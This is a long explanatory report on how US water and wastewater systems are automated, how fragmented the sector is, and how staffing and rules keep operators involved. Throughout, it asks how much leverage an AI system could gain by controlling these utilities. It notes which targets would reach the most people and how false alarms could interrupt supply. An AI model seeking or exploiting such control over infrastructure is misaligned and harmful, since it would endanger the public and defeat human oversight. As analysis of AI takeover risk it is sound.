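# Automation and fragmentation in water and wastewater utilities, and what they mean for the leverage of AI

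## How water and wastewater systems are controlled

A water utility takes water from a well, river or lake, makes it safe to drink and delivers it under pressure through buried pipes. A wastewater utility collects what goes down the drain, removes most of the pollution and returns the water to a river or the sea. Both jobs go on day and night, and much of the work is simple physical tasks such as starting a pump, opening a valve, feeding a chemical or blowing air into a tank. People can do most of this by hand, and for a long time they did. Machines now do much of it, though the share varies by utility.

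Under US law, a public water system is any system, publicly or privately owned, that has at least 15 connections or serves at least 25 people for at least 60 days a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states oversee these systems, which number over 148,000 according to EPA's *Information about Public Water Systems*. This division of one service among many separately owned and operated utilities is usually called fragmentation.

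Leverage is what an actor can obtain or compel because it can run, stop or withhold a service. Control over water seems to offer strong leverage, since nobody can go without water for long. An AI system that sought this control in the United States would face a large number of separate utilities, many of them only partly automated. It is unclear how far the fragmentation and partial automation would limit what the system could gain.

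### From the well to the river

The simplest supply is a well with a pump at the bottom and a tank at the top. The operator, the certified person who runs the system, has to switch the pump on and off and needs to know the water level in the well so that the pump does not run dry. Groundwater may need almost no treatment. Alaska has one class for small groundwater systems that add no chemicals and another for small systems that add one, according to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Operator's Guide For Small Treated and Untreated Public Water Systems in Alaska* (2024).

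River water is harder to treat because it carries clay, plant matter and microbes in amounts that change with every storm. The treatment plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together, then lets the clumps settle, filters out what remains and disinfects the water, usually with chlorine. An operator or an automated system has to measure the water's cloudiness (turbidity), acidity and temperature to choose the coagulant dose, and check afterwards that enough chlorine is left to protect the water in the pipes.

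Pumps then push the treated water up into a tower or a hilltop tank. Its height supplies the pressure, and its volume covers the hours when customers use more water than the plant produces. If a pump stops, the taps keep running until the stored water runs out, so an operator often has hours to react. Further out in the network, the pressure must be high enough for the worst-placed customer but not much higher, because excess pressure wastes energy, wears out pipes and makes leaks worse. Valves do part of this work without a computer. The University of Kentucky describes a pressure-reducing valve that uses hydraulic force against a spring to hold the downstream pressure at a chosen value, which a worker changes by turning a screw.

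Sewage mostly flows downhill by gravity. Where the terrain prevents this, the utility builds a lift station, where sewage collects in a pit and a pump raises it to a higher sewer. The pump has to start when the pit fills. A pit holds far less than a water tower, so if the pump fails, sewage can overflow into streets or basements fairly soon.

At the wastewater plant, screens and settling tanks remove solids before bacteria treat the sewage. The common method is the activated sludge process, which EPA describes as mixing sewage with air and with sludge full of bacteria that consume the organic matter. Blowers must supply the air, sensors or staff must check the dissolved oxygen in the tank, and pumps must return part of the settled sludge to maintain the stock of bacteria. The cleaned water settles again and flows to the river, often after disinfection.

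### One control loop, step by step

Nearly every task on that route has the same structure. A sensor measures something. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value someone has chosen, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a motor or valve, carries out the correction. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this structure in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment.

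A utility with a water tower that holds up to 10 metres of water might want its pump to start when the depth falls to 7 metres and stop when it reaches 9. (The figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.) The level drops in the morning as people shower. A pressure sensor at the foot of the tower converts the depth into an electric current, by convention 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full, so 7 metres gives 4 + 0.7 × 16 = 15.2 milliamps. A broken wire gives zero, so the controller can distinguish it from an empty tank.

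The current arrives at a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and chemical feeders. The PLC converts the current back into a depth and, because the depth has reached the lower setpoint, closes a relay to start the pump. When the current climbs to 18.4 milliamps, which means 9 metres, the PLC opens the relay to stop the pump. The two-metre gap keeps the pump from switching on and off every few minutes.

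Meanwhile, a computer in the control room collects readings from the PLC at fixed intervals, such as the 5 and 60 seconds NIST gives as examples. The computer is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software and communications that staff use to monitor and control many PLCs from one place. A specification from the North Carolina Department of Administration calls for an operator display that gives an overview of all the city's water facilities, with each tank level as a picture and a number, each pump station as running, failed or idle, and each control valve as open or closed. To make the tower fuller before a hot weekend, the operator types in a new setpoint, and the SCADA software sends it to the PLC.

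This kind of control uses feedback, in which the controller measures the result of its own action and corrects it. Feedback is easy with a tank, where the level responds at once. It is harder with coagulant, because the effect of a dose shows up only after the water has mixed and settled, when it is too late to correct. Feedforward avoids this delay by measuring the incoming water and computing the dose before the water reaches the plant's tanks. Olsson (2020), in *Urban water supply automation*, lists turbidity, pH, conductivity and temperature as the usual inputs. Feedforward needs a model of how those inputs relate to the right dose. Because such a model is rarely perfect, he recommends using both methods together, feedforward for an early correction and feedback for accuracy.

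One control loop can also choose the setpoint that another holds. A treatment plant traditionally speeds up or slows down according to the level in its tank. With a forecast of demand over the next 24 or 48 hours, it can instead choose a steadier production rate, which Olsson says improves both water quality and energy use. A learned model fits naturally in the outer loop, which chooses the setpoint, because the pumps and valves can keep working as before.

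### Four ways to fill the same tower

None of this requires a computer. An operator can drive to the tower, read a gauge, drive to the pump house, switch on the pump, and come back later to switch it off. NIST calls this manual mode. A timer that runs the pump from two to five every morning, whatever the water level, would be what NIST calls open-loop control, because the equipment follows fixed settings and nothing checks the result.

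A float switch does better for very little money. The float sinks with the water and tips a switch, which starts the pump. *Tank Level Control*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, recommends float and pressure switches over more sophisticated devices because they fail less often and are easier to repair. Many small systems with a single well use a pressure switch, which the Washington State Department of Health's *Drinking Water Tech Tips* explain. Water enters a tank and squeezes a pocket of air behind a rubber membrane. As customers draw water, the pressure falls, and at a set point the switch starts the well pump. The cushion of air keeps the pump from starting every time somebody opens a tap. This is true closed-loop control, with no person involved in each action, but nobody could log in to any part of it.

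A PLC can also follow simple rules, such as alternating between two pumps, capping the running time of each, or filling the tank at night when electricity is cheap. It does not need to be connected to any other system. NIST notes that small PLC installations generally have no central server or operator screen and run with minimal human involvement. A pump station can therefore be fully automatic without being accessible remotely.

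SCADA links local controllers at remote sites to a central control room. In *System Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)*, a 2002 brief for small systems, Lahlou described wells, tanks and lift stations that report by radio or telephone line to one central computer, and argued that the savings in labour and driving would soon pay for the installation. The layout has changed little since. The local controllers stay in place, and a well-designed one keeps using its last setpoint if the link to the control room fails.

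Many pumps have a switch beside them that can be set to hand, off or automatic. The pump follows the controller's commands only in the automatic position. Whatever the controller commands, the pump runs in the hand position and stays stopped in the off position. Mission Communications' *Tank and Well*, a vendor's description of its monitoring service, mentions an alarm for a pump that does not run when commanded, and lists an operator locking the pump out with this switch as one of the causes.

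### A ladder of automation

Utilities combine these methods in many ways, so any ranking is rough. The table below uses one from the *Anonymous Cybersecurity Survey for U.S. Water and Wastewater Utilities*, a 2022 questionnaire by WaterISAC, the body through which the sector shares information about security threats. WaterISAC asked each utility to pick the description that fitted its control system. The left and middle columns follow the answer options, and the right column is an interpretation that uses the tower example again.

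| Rung | Control system, after WaterISAC | When the tower runs low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely manual, local alarms | A light or siren goes off on site; whoever notices it starts the pump |
| 2 | Completely manual, local and remote alarms | The alarm also reaches an operator elsewhere, who drives out and starts the pump |
| 3 | Manual, with some local automation and remote alarms | A float switch may start the pump; other equipment waits for an operator |
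| 4 | Packaged unit or local automation, remote alarms | A controller on site starts the pump; the operator hears about faults |
| 5 | Integrated SCADA or DCS, control room staffed part of the time | The pump starts by itself; staff can watch and command it, from elsewhere when the room is empty |
| 6 | Integrated SCADA or DCS, control room staffed at all hours | The same, with somebody always at the screens |

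A packaged unit, which WaterISAC calls a "skid", is a piece of treatment equipment that arrives on a frame with its own controls fitted. A distributed control system (DCS) does roughly the same job for the many processes inside one plant as SCADA does for sites spread across a county.

The ladder combines how much the equipment does by itself with how far away a person can be while watching it. Going from rung 1 to rung 2 adds a way to send an alarm but no automation, and going from rung 5 to rung 6 adds a night shift. The step from rung 4 to rung 5 probably matters most for an intruder or an AI system, because from rung 5 up, one computer can command many sites. But a single PLC on rung 4 also offers a way in if it has a modem attached.

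A utility's level of automation also doesn't determine whether its staff could manage without the computers. WaterISAC asked separately whether the utility could run its system by hand, without networked PLCs or SCADA. The possible answers included the whole system, only the treatment plant, only the pipes, some components, and no. WaterISAC also asked whether staff practised manual operation at least once a year. The answers could differ between two plants with identical SCADA if only one had kept its hand switches and enough people to use them. NIST advises designing systems to step down gradually from full automation to an emergency state in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation.

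### What a learned model may do

A utility can have the highest level of automation and use no AI in the current sense. Its PLCs follow rules that an engineer wrote, whereas a learned model derives its rule from data, such as years of records of river turbidity and the corresponding coagulant doses. How much such a model could affect a town's water depends less on how capable it is than on how much the utility lets it do, which can be divided into four degrees.

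A model can be used only to predict, for example to forecast tomorrow morning's demand, and staff decide how to use the forecast. In advisory mode, the model recommends an action, such as filling the tower to 9.5 metres before six o'clock, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. A utility can go further and let the software change the setpoint itself once an operator has approved the change. In closed-loop control, the model changes setpoints or switches equipment without an operator approving each action.

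A person has to agree to each change whether a model advises the operator or writes setpoints with the operator's approval, but the two arrangements need different connections to the control network. A model that only predicts or advises needs data from the network and doesn't have to send anything back. A model that writes setpoints, even approved ones, needs a path into the controls, and the approval step is then software that somebody could misconfigure or bypass. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and those of six more countries. Presumably partly for this reason, the document favours designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to it.

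CISA's guidance is not binding. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to make sure that any process using AI can fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation. CISA places predictive models mostly near the equipment, where they are used to detect faults and support operators' decisions, and large language models mostly in the business offices. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

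Human oversight of AI helps only if the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. Olsson, drawing on the psychologist Bainbridge, argues that as automation improves, people do less, but more depends on what they still do.

The amount of control a model has in a closed loop also varies widely. An engineer can program the PLC to reject any setpoint outside fixed limits. If a model can only move the tower's starting level between 6 and 8 metres, it can waste some electricity and perhaps wear out a pump. A model that can rewrite the PLC's program could also remove the limits, and the tower could then run empty unless somebody knows to turn the switch on the wall.

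## How many utilities there are and whom they serve

A water tower supplies one town or one district of a city, so controlling one affects a few thousand people, or perhaps a few tens of thousands. Whether controlling many towers could affect a large population depends on how many separate systems there are and how many people each serves.

### Counting the drinking water systems

In *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, Epstein, Nost and colleagues counted 142,489 active public water systems in EPA's data as of July 2025. About a third of them, 49,138, are community water systems, which serve the same people all year. Another 76,410 serve places where people come and go, such as campgrounds. The remaining 16,941 regularly serve the same people somewhere other than at home, such as at a school with its own well.

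Other published totals are higher, including the 148,000 on EPA's general page. EPA's *Learn about Capacity Development* page gives 156,000, the Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* gives about 144,650, and EPA's 2024 report to Congress, *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States*, gives 146,585 for 2021. Counts from different dates should differ somewhat, because states send EPA new records every quarter and systems open, close and merge. But EPA last updated the page with the 156,000 total only two months after the date of the data that gave 142,489, so changes between those dates can't explain the difference. The 156,000 is most likely an old number that nobody has replaced. The country had about 167,000 public water systems in 2000 and has fewer now, so a higher total is probably an older one.

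Systems at campgrounds, petrol stations and similar places account for about two-thirds of that fall. The number of community systems has fallen less, from about 54,000 in 2000 to 49,738 in 2021 and 49,138 in 2025. These systems supply people's homes, so they matter most for questions about leverage.

The share of systems that are small, meaning they serve 10,000 people or fewer, also depends on which total is used. More than 97 percent of all public water systems are small, but that total includes places such as roadside restaurants with their own wells. Among community systems, the share is 91 percent.

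The population figures are rougher than the counts. Community systems reported serving 315.6 million people in 2021, which would be about 95 percent of the country, but EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* puts the share at about 90 percent. The reported total probably includes some double counting. Most people outside these systems have private wells, which federal drinking water law does not regulate.

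### Most systems are small, but most people use large ones

Brookings' *Water systems everywhere, a lot of pipes to fix* gives an older count of systems by size. EPA's report to Congress gives percentages for 2021, which the table converts into approximate numbers of systems.

| People served by each system | Systems, older count (Brookings) | Systems, 2021 (from EPA's percentages) | Share of all people served |
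|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer ("very small") | 28,300 | about 26,900 | – |
| 501 to 10,000 | 18,600 | about 18,400 | – |
| All small systems (10,000 or fewer) | 46,900 | about 45,300 | 18%, later 21% |
| More than 10,000 | 4,200 | about 4,500 | 82%, later 79% |

Over half of all community systems are very small, serving at most 500 people each. The largest 4,500 or so supply roughly 250 million people. According to EPA, its map of service areas covered just over 44,000 community systems as of March 2026, and these served about 99 percent of the people who get water from any community system. The 5,000 or so systems missing from the map therefore serve about 1 percent.

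Estimates of the share of people on small systems differ slightly. The Congressional Research Service puts it at about 17 percent, close to the older Brookings figure, while EPA's 2021 data imply 21 percent. The gap probably comes from differences in counting rather than a real increase, since the number of small systems has been falling.

Brookings also divides the middle group into 13,700 systems serving 501 to 3,300 people and 4,900 serving 3,301 to 10,000. By law, community systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyberattack, and prepare an emergency plan. On the Brookings figures, that duty applies to about 9,100 systems and leaves out 42,000. In 2000, systems serving 3,300 people or fewer made up 85 percent of community systems but served about 10 percent of the people.

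Perhaps 500 or 600 of the largest community water systems, about one in a hundred, supply half of the people on such systems, or about 158 million people in 2021. The number is this small because large systems vary widely in size, from 10,000 people to the more than eight million in New York City. EPA's inventory from around 2011 listed roughly 400 systems with more than 100,000 people each, which together supplied about 46 percent of everyone on a community system. The estimate adds enough of the next largest systems to reach half. It is rough and somewhat old, but better data would be unlikely to raise it into the thousands.

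So the sector has many systems, but a small share of them serve most of the people. An intruder who broke into systems at random would mostly reach those serving mobile home parks and villages, while one who chose targets by size could ignore nearly all of the 49,000 systems.

Even large metropolitan areas are served by many separate water systems. Brookings found 176 systems that each served more than 10,000 people in the New York metropolitan area, 173 around Chicago, 119 around Los Angeles and 111 around Boston. The hundred largest metropolitan areas averaged about 25. EPA uses the Twin Cities in Minnesota as an example of an urban area where cities, homeowners' associations and mobile home parks can each run their own supply. Somebody who controlled the central city's system would not control the suburbs' water unless the suburbs bought it from that system.

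### Wastewater plants

EPA's *2022 CWNS Report to Congress* (2024), based on a national survey of investment needs, counted 17,544 publicly owned wastewater treatment works serving 270.4 million people, or 82 percent of the population. Most other households use septic tanks. The average plant serves about 15,400 people, more than twice the average for a community water system, partly because rural homes that get piped water often have no sewer.

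The same survey counted only 14,748 plants in 2012. The country is unlikely to have built nearly 2,800 in ten years, since EPA projects only 135 more between 2022 and 2042, though it warns that this projection may miss some future plants. Better reporting and changes in classification probably explain much of the increase.

Wastewater plants vary in size about as much as water systems do. According to Statista's *Number of publicly owned wastewater treatment works (POTWs) in the United States* (2024), which draws on EPA data, 43.4 percent of the plants can treat less than 0.25 million gallons a day, and only 74 can treat more than 100 million. Engineers often allow about 100 gallons per person per day, so the small plants would each serve up to 2,500 people, and the 74 largest could each serve a million or more. The largest plants may serve fewer residents than that, because part of their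 capacity is for factories and rain.

EPA's figures for small communities cover 14,457 survey entries and 32.8 million people, about 12 percent of those served by public treatment works. An entry can be a sewer network or a pumping station as well as a plant, so 14,457 is not the number of small treatment plants. The number of plants also differs from the number of utilities, since a large city may run several plants.

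### Why the systems stay separate

About 76 percent of community systems use only groundwater. A town with a good well doesn't need its neighbour's water, and when most of these systems began, laying a main across miles of farmland would have been pointless. There is no national water grid, and two neighbouring systems may have no physical connection. Electric utilities share transmission lines that carry power across several states, but water is heavy and cheap, so pumping it a long way rarely pays. NAWC (2026), the trade association of private water companies, still complains of a fragmented "water grid" and contrasts 52,000 community systems with 3,300 electric utilities.

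New small systems have also appeared close to cities. The National Research Council's *Safe Water From Every Tap* (1997) describes developers who tried to save money by not connecting to city water. They built a separate supply for the new houses and later handed it to a homeowners' association, which might not know how to run it. In Kitsap County, near Seattle, the number of regulated systems rose from 216 in 1987 to 255 in 1995, and the number with 3 to 14 connections rose from 453 to 810. State water law was partly to blame. A small new system needed no water rights permit, but a large utility needed additional rights before it could take on more customers, and a decision could take five years.

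Small systems are expensive per person served. The National Research Council estimated that a treatment plant for about 1,500 people costs more than three times as much per person to build as a plant for 15,000. In one small Connecticut community, repairing the failing system would have raised the yearly bill from $144 to $1,000. The community joined a larger system instead, and the bill rose to $269.

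Despite these savings, many small systems remain separate, often because of the cost of the connecting pipe and the question of who will pay for it. Aroma Park, an Illinois village of about 700 people, needed a two-mile main that cost about $300,000. A state grant covered half and the neighbouring company paid the rest. Onnalinda in Pennsylvania had only 18 homes, and its residents were boiling their water because the village could not afford to replace a broken chlorinator. Connecting it to the nearest large utility would have cost $286,000, almost $16,000 per home. The utility wanted a grant or other inducement before taking on the village, because revenue from the customers would never cover the work.

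Local control matters too. Aroma Park kept its employees and ownership of its pipes but bought its water from the company. EPA calls a system that buys finished water from another system a consecutive system. The federal count lists it separately, but it depends on its supplier every day. If the supply stops, the buyer has only its storage and any wells it has kept working. The count therefore overstates how independent the systems are and how much protection fragmentation gives. A wholesaler could be an attractive target even if its own retail system looked small.

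### One owner, many systems

The federal government counts a set of sources, plants and pipes as one system, and one owner can have many systems. Local governments and private owners together own 95 percent of community systems, split almost equally between them, according to EPA's report to Congress. Private owners include homeowners' associations and companies with shareholders. Federal and state agencies and Tribes own most of the rest. Most people are customers of large public systems, according to EPA's *Community Water System Survey*, so private owners' share of customers is much smaller than their share of systems.

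American Water, the largest private owner, claims about 14 million water and wastewater customers in 14 states and on 19 military installations (American Water, 2026). It is merging with Essential Utilities, which serves about 5.5 million people across nine states. Together they serve at most about 6 percent of the people on community systems, and the true share is lower because some of Essential's customers buy only gas. The combined company would have more than 4.7 million water and wastewater connections, which is very large for the sector.

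Common ownership doesn't by itself connect water systems. When a company buys a village supply, the wells and pipes usually stay as they were, and the village remains a separate system in the federal data. But the company may replace the controls and give a central team remote access to dozens of towns. The number of systems is then a poor guide to the number of places from which somebody could control them. It is also a poor guide to the reach of a fault in equipment that the company has installed everywhere, because the same fault could affect many systems.

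A town can also keep its system and hire a company to run it. EPA's data put these publicly owned, privately operated systems in a separate category, which is small. Washington State used a similar arrangement to slow the spread of new systems like those in Kitsap County. Under a 1995 law, a state-certified "satellite" operator must own or manage any new system that no neighbouring utility can serve. One operator may run many unconnected systems. This gives small communities access to skills they could not afford alone, but a mistake or a compromised password at that one organisation could affect all of them.

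Two purchases from the autumn of 2026 show what buyers take on. Essential Utilities' *Aqua New Jersey Acquires Lake Tamarack Water System* (2026) reports that the company's New Jersey subsidiary paid $113,000 for a system with about 255 customers. The company expects to spend about $1.4 million on the system over the next several years, which is about twelve times the purchase price and $5,500 per customer, and it lists cybersecurity among the demands it must meet. In a larger purchase, Missouri American Water (2026) paid $34.5 million for the water and sewer systems of Neosho, Missouri, which have about 5,400 customers each. It took on 25 employees and plans to invest about $35 million over five years. Both accounts come from the companies' own announcements, so they focus on the improvements and include little about later water bills.

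### Countries with few utilities, and countries with many

The Netherlands has ten drinking water companies for about 18 million people, and provinces and municipalities own nearly all the shares. In England, nine regional companies treat the sewage of almost the whole country and supply most of its drinking water, while a few smaller companies supply the rest. The regional companies have been private since 1989, but the regional pattern dates from 1974, when a new law merged well over a thousand local bodies in England and Wales into ten regional authorities.

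Germany never had a merger on that scale. It has more than 5,000 water suppliers, most of them municipal, for about 84 million people. Japan also leaves water mainly to its municipalities and has roughly 1,300 utilities above the smallest class for about 120 million people. The average Dutch company serves about 1.8 million people, compared with about 90,000 for a Japanese utility, 15,000 for a German one and 6,300 for an American community system.

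That last comparison exaggerates the difference, because the American figure counts systems and the others count organisations. A Dutch company runs many treatment plants and well fields, some of which would be separate systems in the American count. Counting American owners instead would reduce the total, perhaps considerably, because a company like American Water owns many systems. But no plausible adjustment would bring the United States close to a thousand utilities, let alone ten.

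A Dutch or English water company still has many pumping stations, each with local controls, but it has one management, one purchasing department and probably one or a few control rooms for an area with millions of people. An AI system that gained the trust of that management, or access to those control rooms, could reach far more people than it could through the typical American utility. However, a company of this size can afford security staff, which a village cannot.

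### Consolidation policy in 2026

The United States has no national programme of forced utility mergers like the one in England and Wales. Federal law mostly tries to prevent weak new systems and to help existing ones cope. Under the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, states that want their full share of federal loan money must ensure that community systems that began operating after 1 October 1999 have the technical skill, management and finances to meet the standards. A state also may not lend from the federally supported revolving fund to a system that lacks these capacities, unless the loan will bring it into compliance and the owner agrees to any necessary changes in how it runs. This gives states some bargaining power over a failing system that needs money, but it doesn't force a solvent village system to merge with another.

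Loans and grants are very important to consolidation, as the pipe to Aroma Park showed. Epstein and colleagues report that the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting federal support for the state revolving funds to a tenth of its previous level. That would leave states with less money to offer a large utility for taking on a poor neighbouring one.

Reasonable evidence supports consolidation, although its loudest advocates are also buyers of utilities. NAWC argues that larger systems have fewer water quality violations and charge lower rates. EPA's data support the claim about violations. In 2021, small systems had health-based violations at 1.7 times the rate of large ones. Merging systems could reduce violations, but it could also bring more people under a single operator and so weaken whatever protection fragmentation provides.

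For now the change is slow. The number of community systems fell by about 1 percent between 2017 and 2021, while the number of people they served rose by about 3 percent. Since 2000 the country has had a net loss of roughly 200 systems a year, and at that rate halving the number would take more than a century.

State utility commissions often decide whether individual sales can go ahead, and the process takes time. Neosho's council approved its sale in August 2025, the Missouri commission approved it in June 2026, and the purchase closed in September. The merger of American Water and Essential Utilities needs approval from several commissions. By 6 November 2026, Kentucky, Ohio, Virginia and Illinois had approved it. In Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Texas and New Jersey, the companies had reached settlements that the commissions still had to review. American Water expects to complete the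 merger by the end of March 2027. Both companies' systems would then be under one management but would remain physically separate.

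## How small systems are operated and how much is automated

The typical American water system is small and draws on groundwater, so it consists of little more than a well, a shed and a tank. One person usually runs it, often for only part of the day. No one appears to keep national data on how much of that work is automated. Estimates from published surveys differ widely, mostly because the surveys covered different kinds of utilities.

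### A morning at a one-well system

A village of 400 people might have one well, one treatment chemical and one water tower. The figures here are invented but ordinary. The operator reads the water meter at the pump house and subtracts yesterday's reading to find that the village used 40,000 gallons, or 100 per person. A counter on the well pump shows that it ran for 6.7 hours, which is about right for a pump that delivers 100 gallons a minute. If the pump had needed nine hours for the same amount, it would be wearing out, or the water level in the well would be dropping. If the village had used 60,000 gallons in cool weather, a buried pipe would probably be leaking.

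Checking the chlorine takes longer. A small feed pump injects diluted bleach from a plastic tank into the pipe whenever the well pump runs. The tank has gone down by 4 gallons since yesterday, while the well pump has delivered 40,000 gallons of water. The solution contains 10,000 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so the average dose was 4 × 10,000 / 40,000 = 1 milligram per litre. The operator fills a vial at a tap, adds a powder that turns pink if there is chlorine in the water, and puts the vial in a handheld meter, which reads 0.6 milligrams per litre. The other 0.4 has reacted with iron, organic matter and the pipe walls. If the tank level hadn't moved, it would mean that the feed pump had jammed or lost its prime and the village was drinking undisinfected water, even though the well pump was working.

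At this rate a 50-gallon tank lasts about twelve days. The operator refills it every week or so with strong bleach and water. Small systems seldom automate this job, so even a village whose pumps all start and stop automatically will run out of chlorine within two weeks if nobody refills the tank.

The last stop is the tower, where the operator compares the gauge with the level the controller reports, checks the hatch and vent screens, and in winter looks for ice. The operator also sends one sample a month to a laboratory to be tested for bacteria, the federal minimum for a system of this size. The round might take an hour or two. The same person may then repair a leak, plough snow for the village or drive to another job.

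At night a float or pressure switch runs the well pump. If the water level in the tower drops too low, a dialler phones the operator. In villages without a dialler, a customer phones instead. Among groundwater systems that must disinfect to a set standard, federal rules let those serving 3,300 people or fewer take one chlorine reading a day but require larger ones to measure continuously.

Driving increases quickly with the number of sites. Wastewater Digest's *Small Town SCADA Yields Big-Time Results* describes a water company with about 2,000 customers whose staff had to visit the treatment plants and tanks several times a day to look for problems. Heavy storms often cut the phone lines that linked the sites, and employees then had to go out to adjust the controls by hand. The article promotes SCADA, so it may exaggerate the problems with the earlier arrangement, but the routine it describes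 is common.

Small wastewater systems can be even slower. Many small towns treat their sewage in lagoons, large shallow ponds where bacteria and sunlight clean it over weeks. The operator walks the banks, takes samples and opens a valve when it's time to discharge. The lift stations that pump sewage to the lagoon need more attention.

### Why river water needs more attention

Well water changes little from one day to the next, so yesterday's chlorine setting is usually right today, but a river can turn muddy in an afternoon. As it does, the plant operator has to raise the coagulant dose by the right amount, because too little or too much can leave fine particles in the water. More mud also clogs the filters sooner. The operator must then backwash them (run clean water through them in reverse) and monitor the first water they produce afterwards.

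The State of Oregon's *Standard Operating Procedures Needed At Surface Water Treatment Plants* lists many tasks, including starting up, shutting down, backwashing, changing coagulant doses, calibrating pumps and instruments, and separate daily, weekly, monthly, six-monthly and yearly routines. It also covers the streaming current monitor, which measures the electric charge left on particles after the coagulant is added. The charge indicates whether the dose was about right well before the water reaches the filters. But the monitor drifts and gets dirty, so a plant that buys one to save labour also has to maintain it.

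In California, the Imperial County Public Health Department's *Operations Plan Requirements* (2025) call for each plan to include a schedule of samples taken by hand for turbidity, pH, temperature, chlorine and bacteria. The plan must also list each operator's name, grade, certificate number, and home and work telephone numbers, evidently so that the county can reach a particular person at any hour.

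Inattention also has worse consequences at a river plant. Some parasites in river water, notably *Cryptosporidium*, survive chlorine, so the filters have to catch them. If the coagulant feed stops and nobody notices, water that looks only slightly cloudy can carry the parasites into the town's storage tanks. Federal rules therefore generally require a plant of the usual design to measure the turbidity of the water from each filter every 15 minutes, which in practice means using an instrument.

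Some small systems avoid most of this by using bag or cartridge filters, which strain the water without coagulant. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board, which represents the regulators of ten states and Ontario, includes a policy on these filters in its *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), which engineers usually call the Ten States Standards. Under this policy, the incoming water should have a turbidity below 3 units, which rules out many rivers unless the water is cleaned first. The operator replaces the filter when the pressure lost across it reaches a limit, typically 15 pounds per square inch. The board does not require full automation for these plants, but it considers it important that a qualified operator is available to run them.

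The difference between wells and rivers matters for AI's leverage because surface-water plants supply most of the people on community systems. A village well can run for days on a float switch and a tank of bleach, but treating river water for a city requires frequent adjustment by people or machines. The city therefore has more reason to automate, and would suffer more if the automation failed.

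### How few people do the work

The Labor Department counts roughly 120,000 water and wastewater operators in the country, which has about 67,000 community water systems and public wastewater plants. That is an average of fewer than two operators each. Since a large city plant can employ dozens, thousands of small systems must have less than one full-time operator.

A plant that needs an operator on site at all hours needs more than four full-time people, because a week has 168 hours and a working week has about 40. Holidays and illness raise that to five. A town of 1,500 can hardly support that many. Small surface-water plants therefore often run for one shift, fill the town's tanks and shut down until morning. The tanks supply the town overnight, so the plant needs neither a night shift nor electronics to replace it.

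Small systems can also stretch their staff by sharing them. Rural water associations have long employed "circuit riders", experts who drive between small systems to help with problems. An older brief from West Virginia University describes an electronic version that EPA was evaluating, in which one qualified operator would monitor and control several small plants from a central computer and visit only those in trouble. This could give a village better supervision than a part-timer who visits once a day. But one computer would then control several villages' pumps and chemical feeders, and the same brief warns that hackers can reach SCADA systems that operate over the internet.

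Wastewater Digest's *NAWC and Bluefield Research highlight workforce challenges and solutions* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 utilities and other organisations in 18 states. Interviewees described an ageing workforce, limits on what they could pay and competition from other industries. Some were recruiting through internships and "second chance" hiring. Most of the companies the article names as examples are large private ones with personnel departments, so a village board looking for one part-time operator probably finds hiring harder.

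The number and timing of retirements are less certain. In *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, Xylem expects 30 percent of the US water workforce to retire by 2030. Xylem sells equipment and software to utilities and uses the figure to argue for AI, so the figure deserves some caution. The engineering firm Black & Veatch, which also sells to utilities, surveyed more than 600 people in the US water industry for its 2026 report and found a continuing loss of experienced staff, especially in operations, maintenance and engineering.

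In a late 2025 survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), the sector's main professional body, 56 percent of respondents said they generally need overtime to cover on-call duty and 54 percent said they need it for emergency repairs (*Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry*, 2026). Executives also reported effects on morale and budgets. A utility that already relies on overtime for ordinary breakdowns would struggle to staff every pump and valve if its control system failed for a week.

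A shortage of staff can give a small utility a reason to automate while also making automation harder. A utility with nobody to send to the site has a strong reason to let a controller run the pumps, but it also has nobody to install the controller, calibrate its sensors or notice when it is wrong. Automation may therefore reduce the number of daily visits without increasing the local skill available when the equipment fails.

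### The rules that keep an operator within reach

In 1996 Congress told EPA to set minimum standards for certifying operators, and EPA published them in 1999. The states run the certification programs, grading systems by size and complexity and operators by examination, schooling and experience. Someone qualified to run a well system that adds one chemical may not take charge of a plant that treats river water. The federal standards cover community systems and those that regularly serve the same people at a school or workplace, but not most campgrounds and roadside restaurants. A state without an adequate program can lose a fifth of its federal loan money for drinking water.

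A certified operator has to be available whenever the system runs, but EPA counts off-site operators as available if they can be contacted in time to act. A part-time operator with a mobile phone can meet this requirement at a simple well. Certificates are issued to people, so a utility that lets software choose its chemical doses still needs someone with the right grade of certificate to be responsible for them.

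Surface-water plants face stricter conditions. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board expects full-time operators at packaged plants on surface water unless the state has approved an automation plan. Its policy on unattended operation sets out what an approval would take. The utility starts with an engineering report that identifies each critical part of the plant, how the system will monitor it and what happens when equipment, power or communications fail. The main conditions are then:

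- A certified operator checks the plant in person at least once a day.
- Another certified operator, or the same one, is on standby at all times, with remote control and within a reasonable travelling time.
- Staff can operate all the treatment equipment by hand.
- The plant shuts itself down on any major alarm and may not restart automatically.
- The town has enough stored water to cover an interruption.
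- Staff check the communications and controls every week.
- The utility runs a trial of at least six months with a certified operator on duty, and tests how each critical component responds to faults.

The ban on automatic restarts probably does more than any other condition to keep a person involved. The software may stop the plant without permission, but a person has to decide that it is safe to restart. As long as the tanks are full, a needless stop is safer than a missed one, because a town can drink stored water for some hours but can't take back contaminated water. An intruder who only wanted to interrupt the supply could exploit this by triggering false alarms. The length of the interruption would then depend on the stored water and the standby operator.

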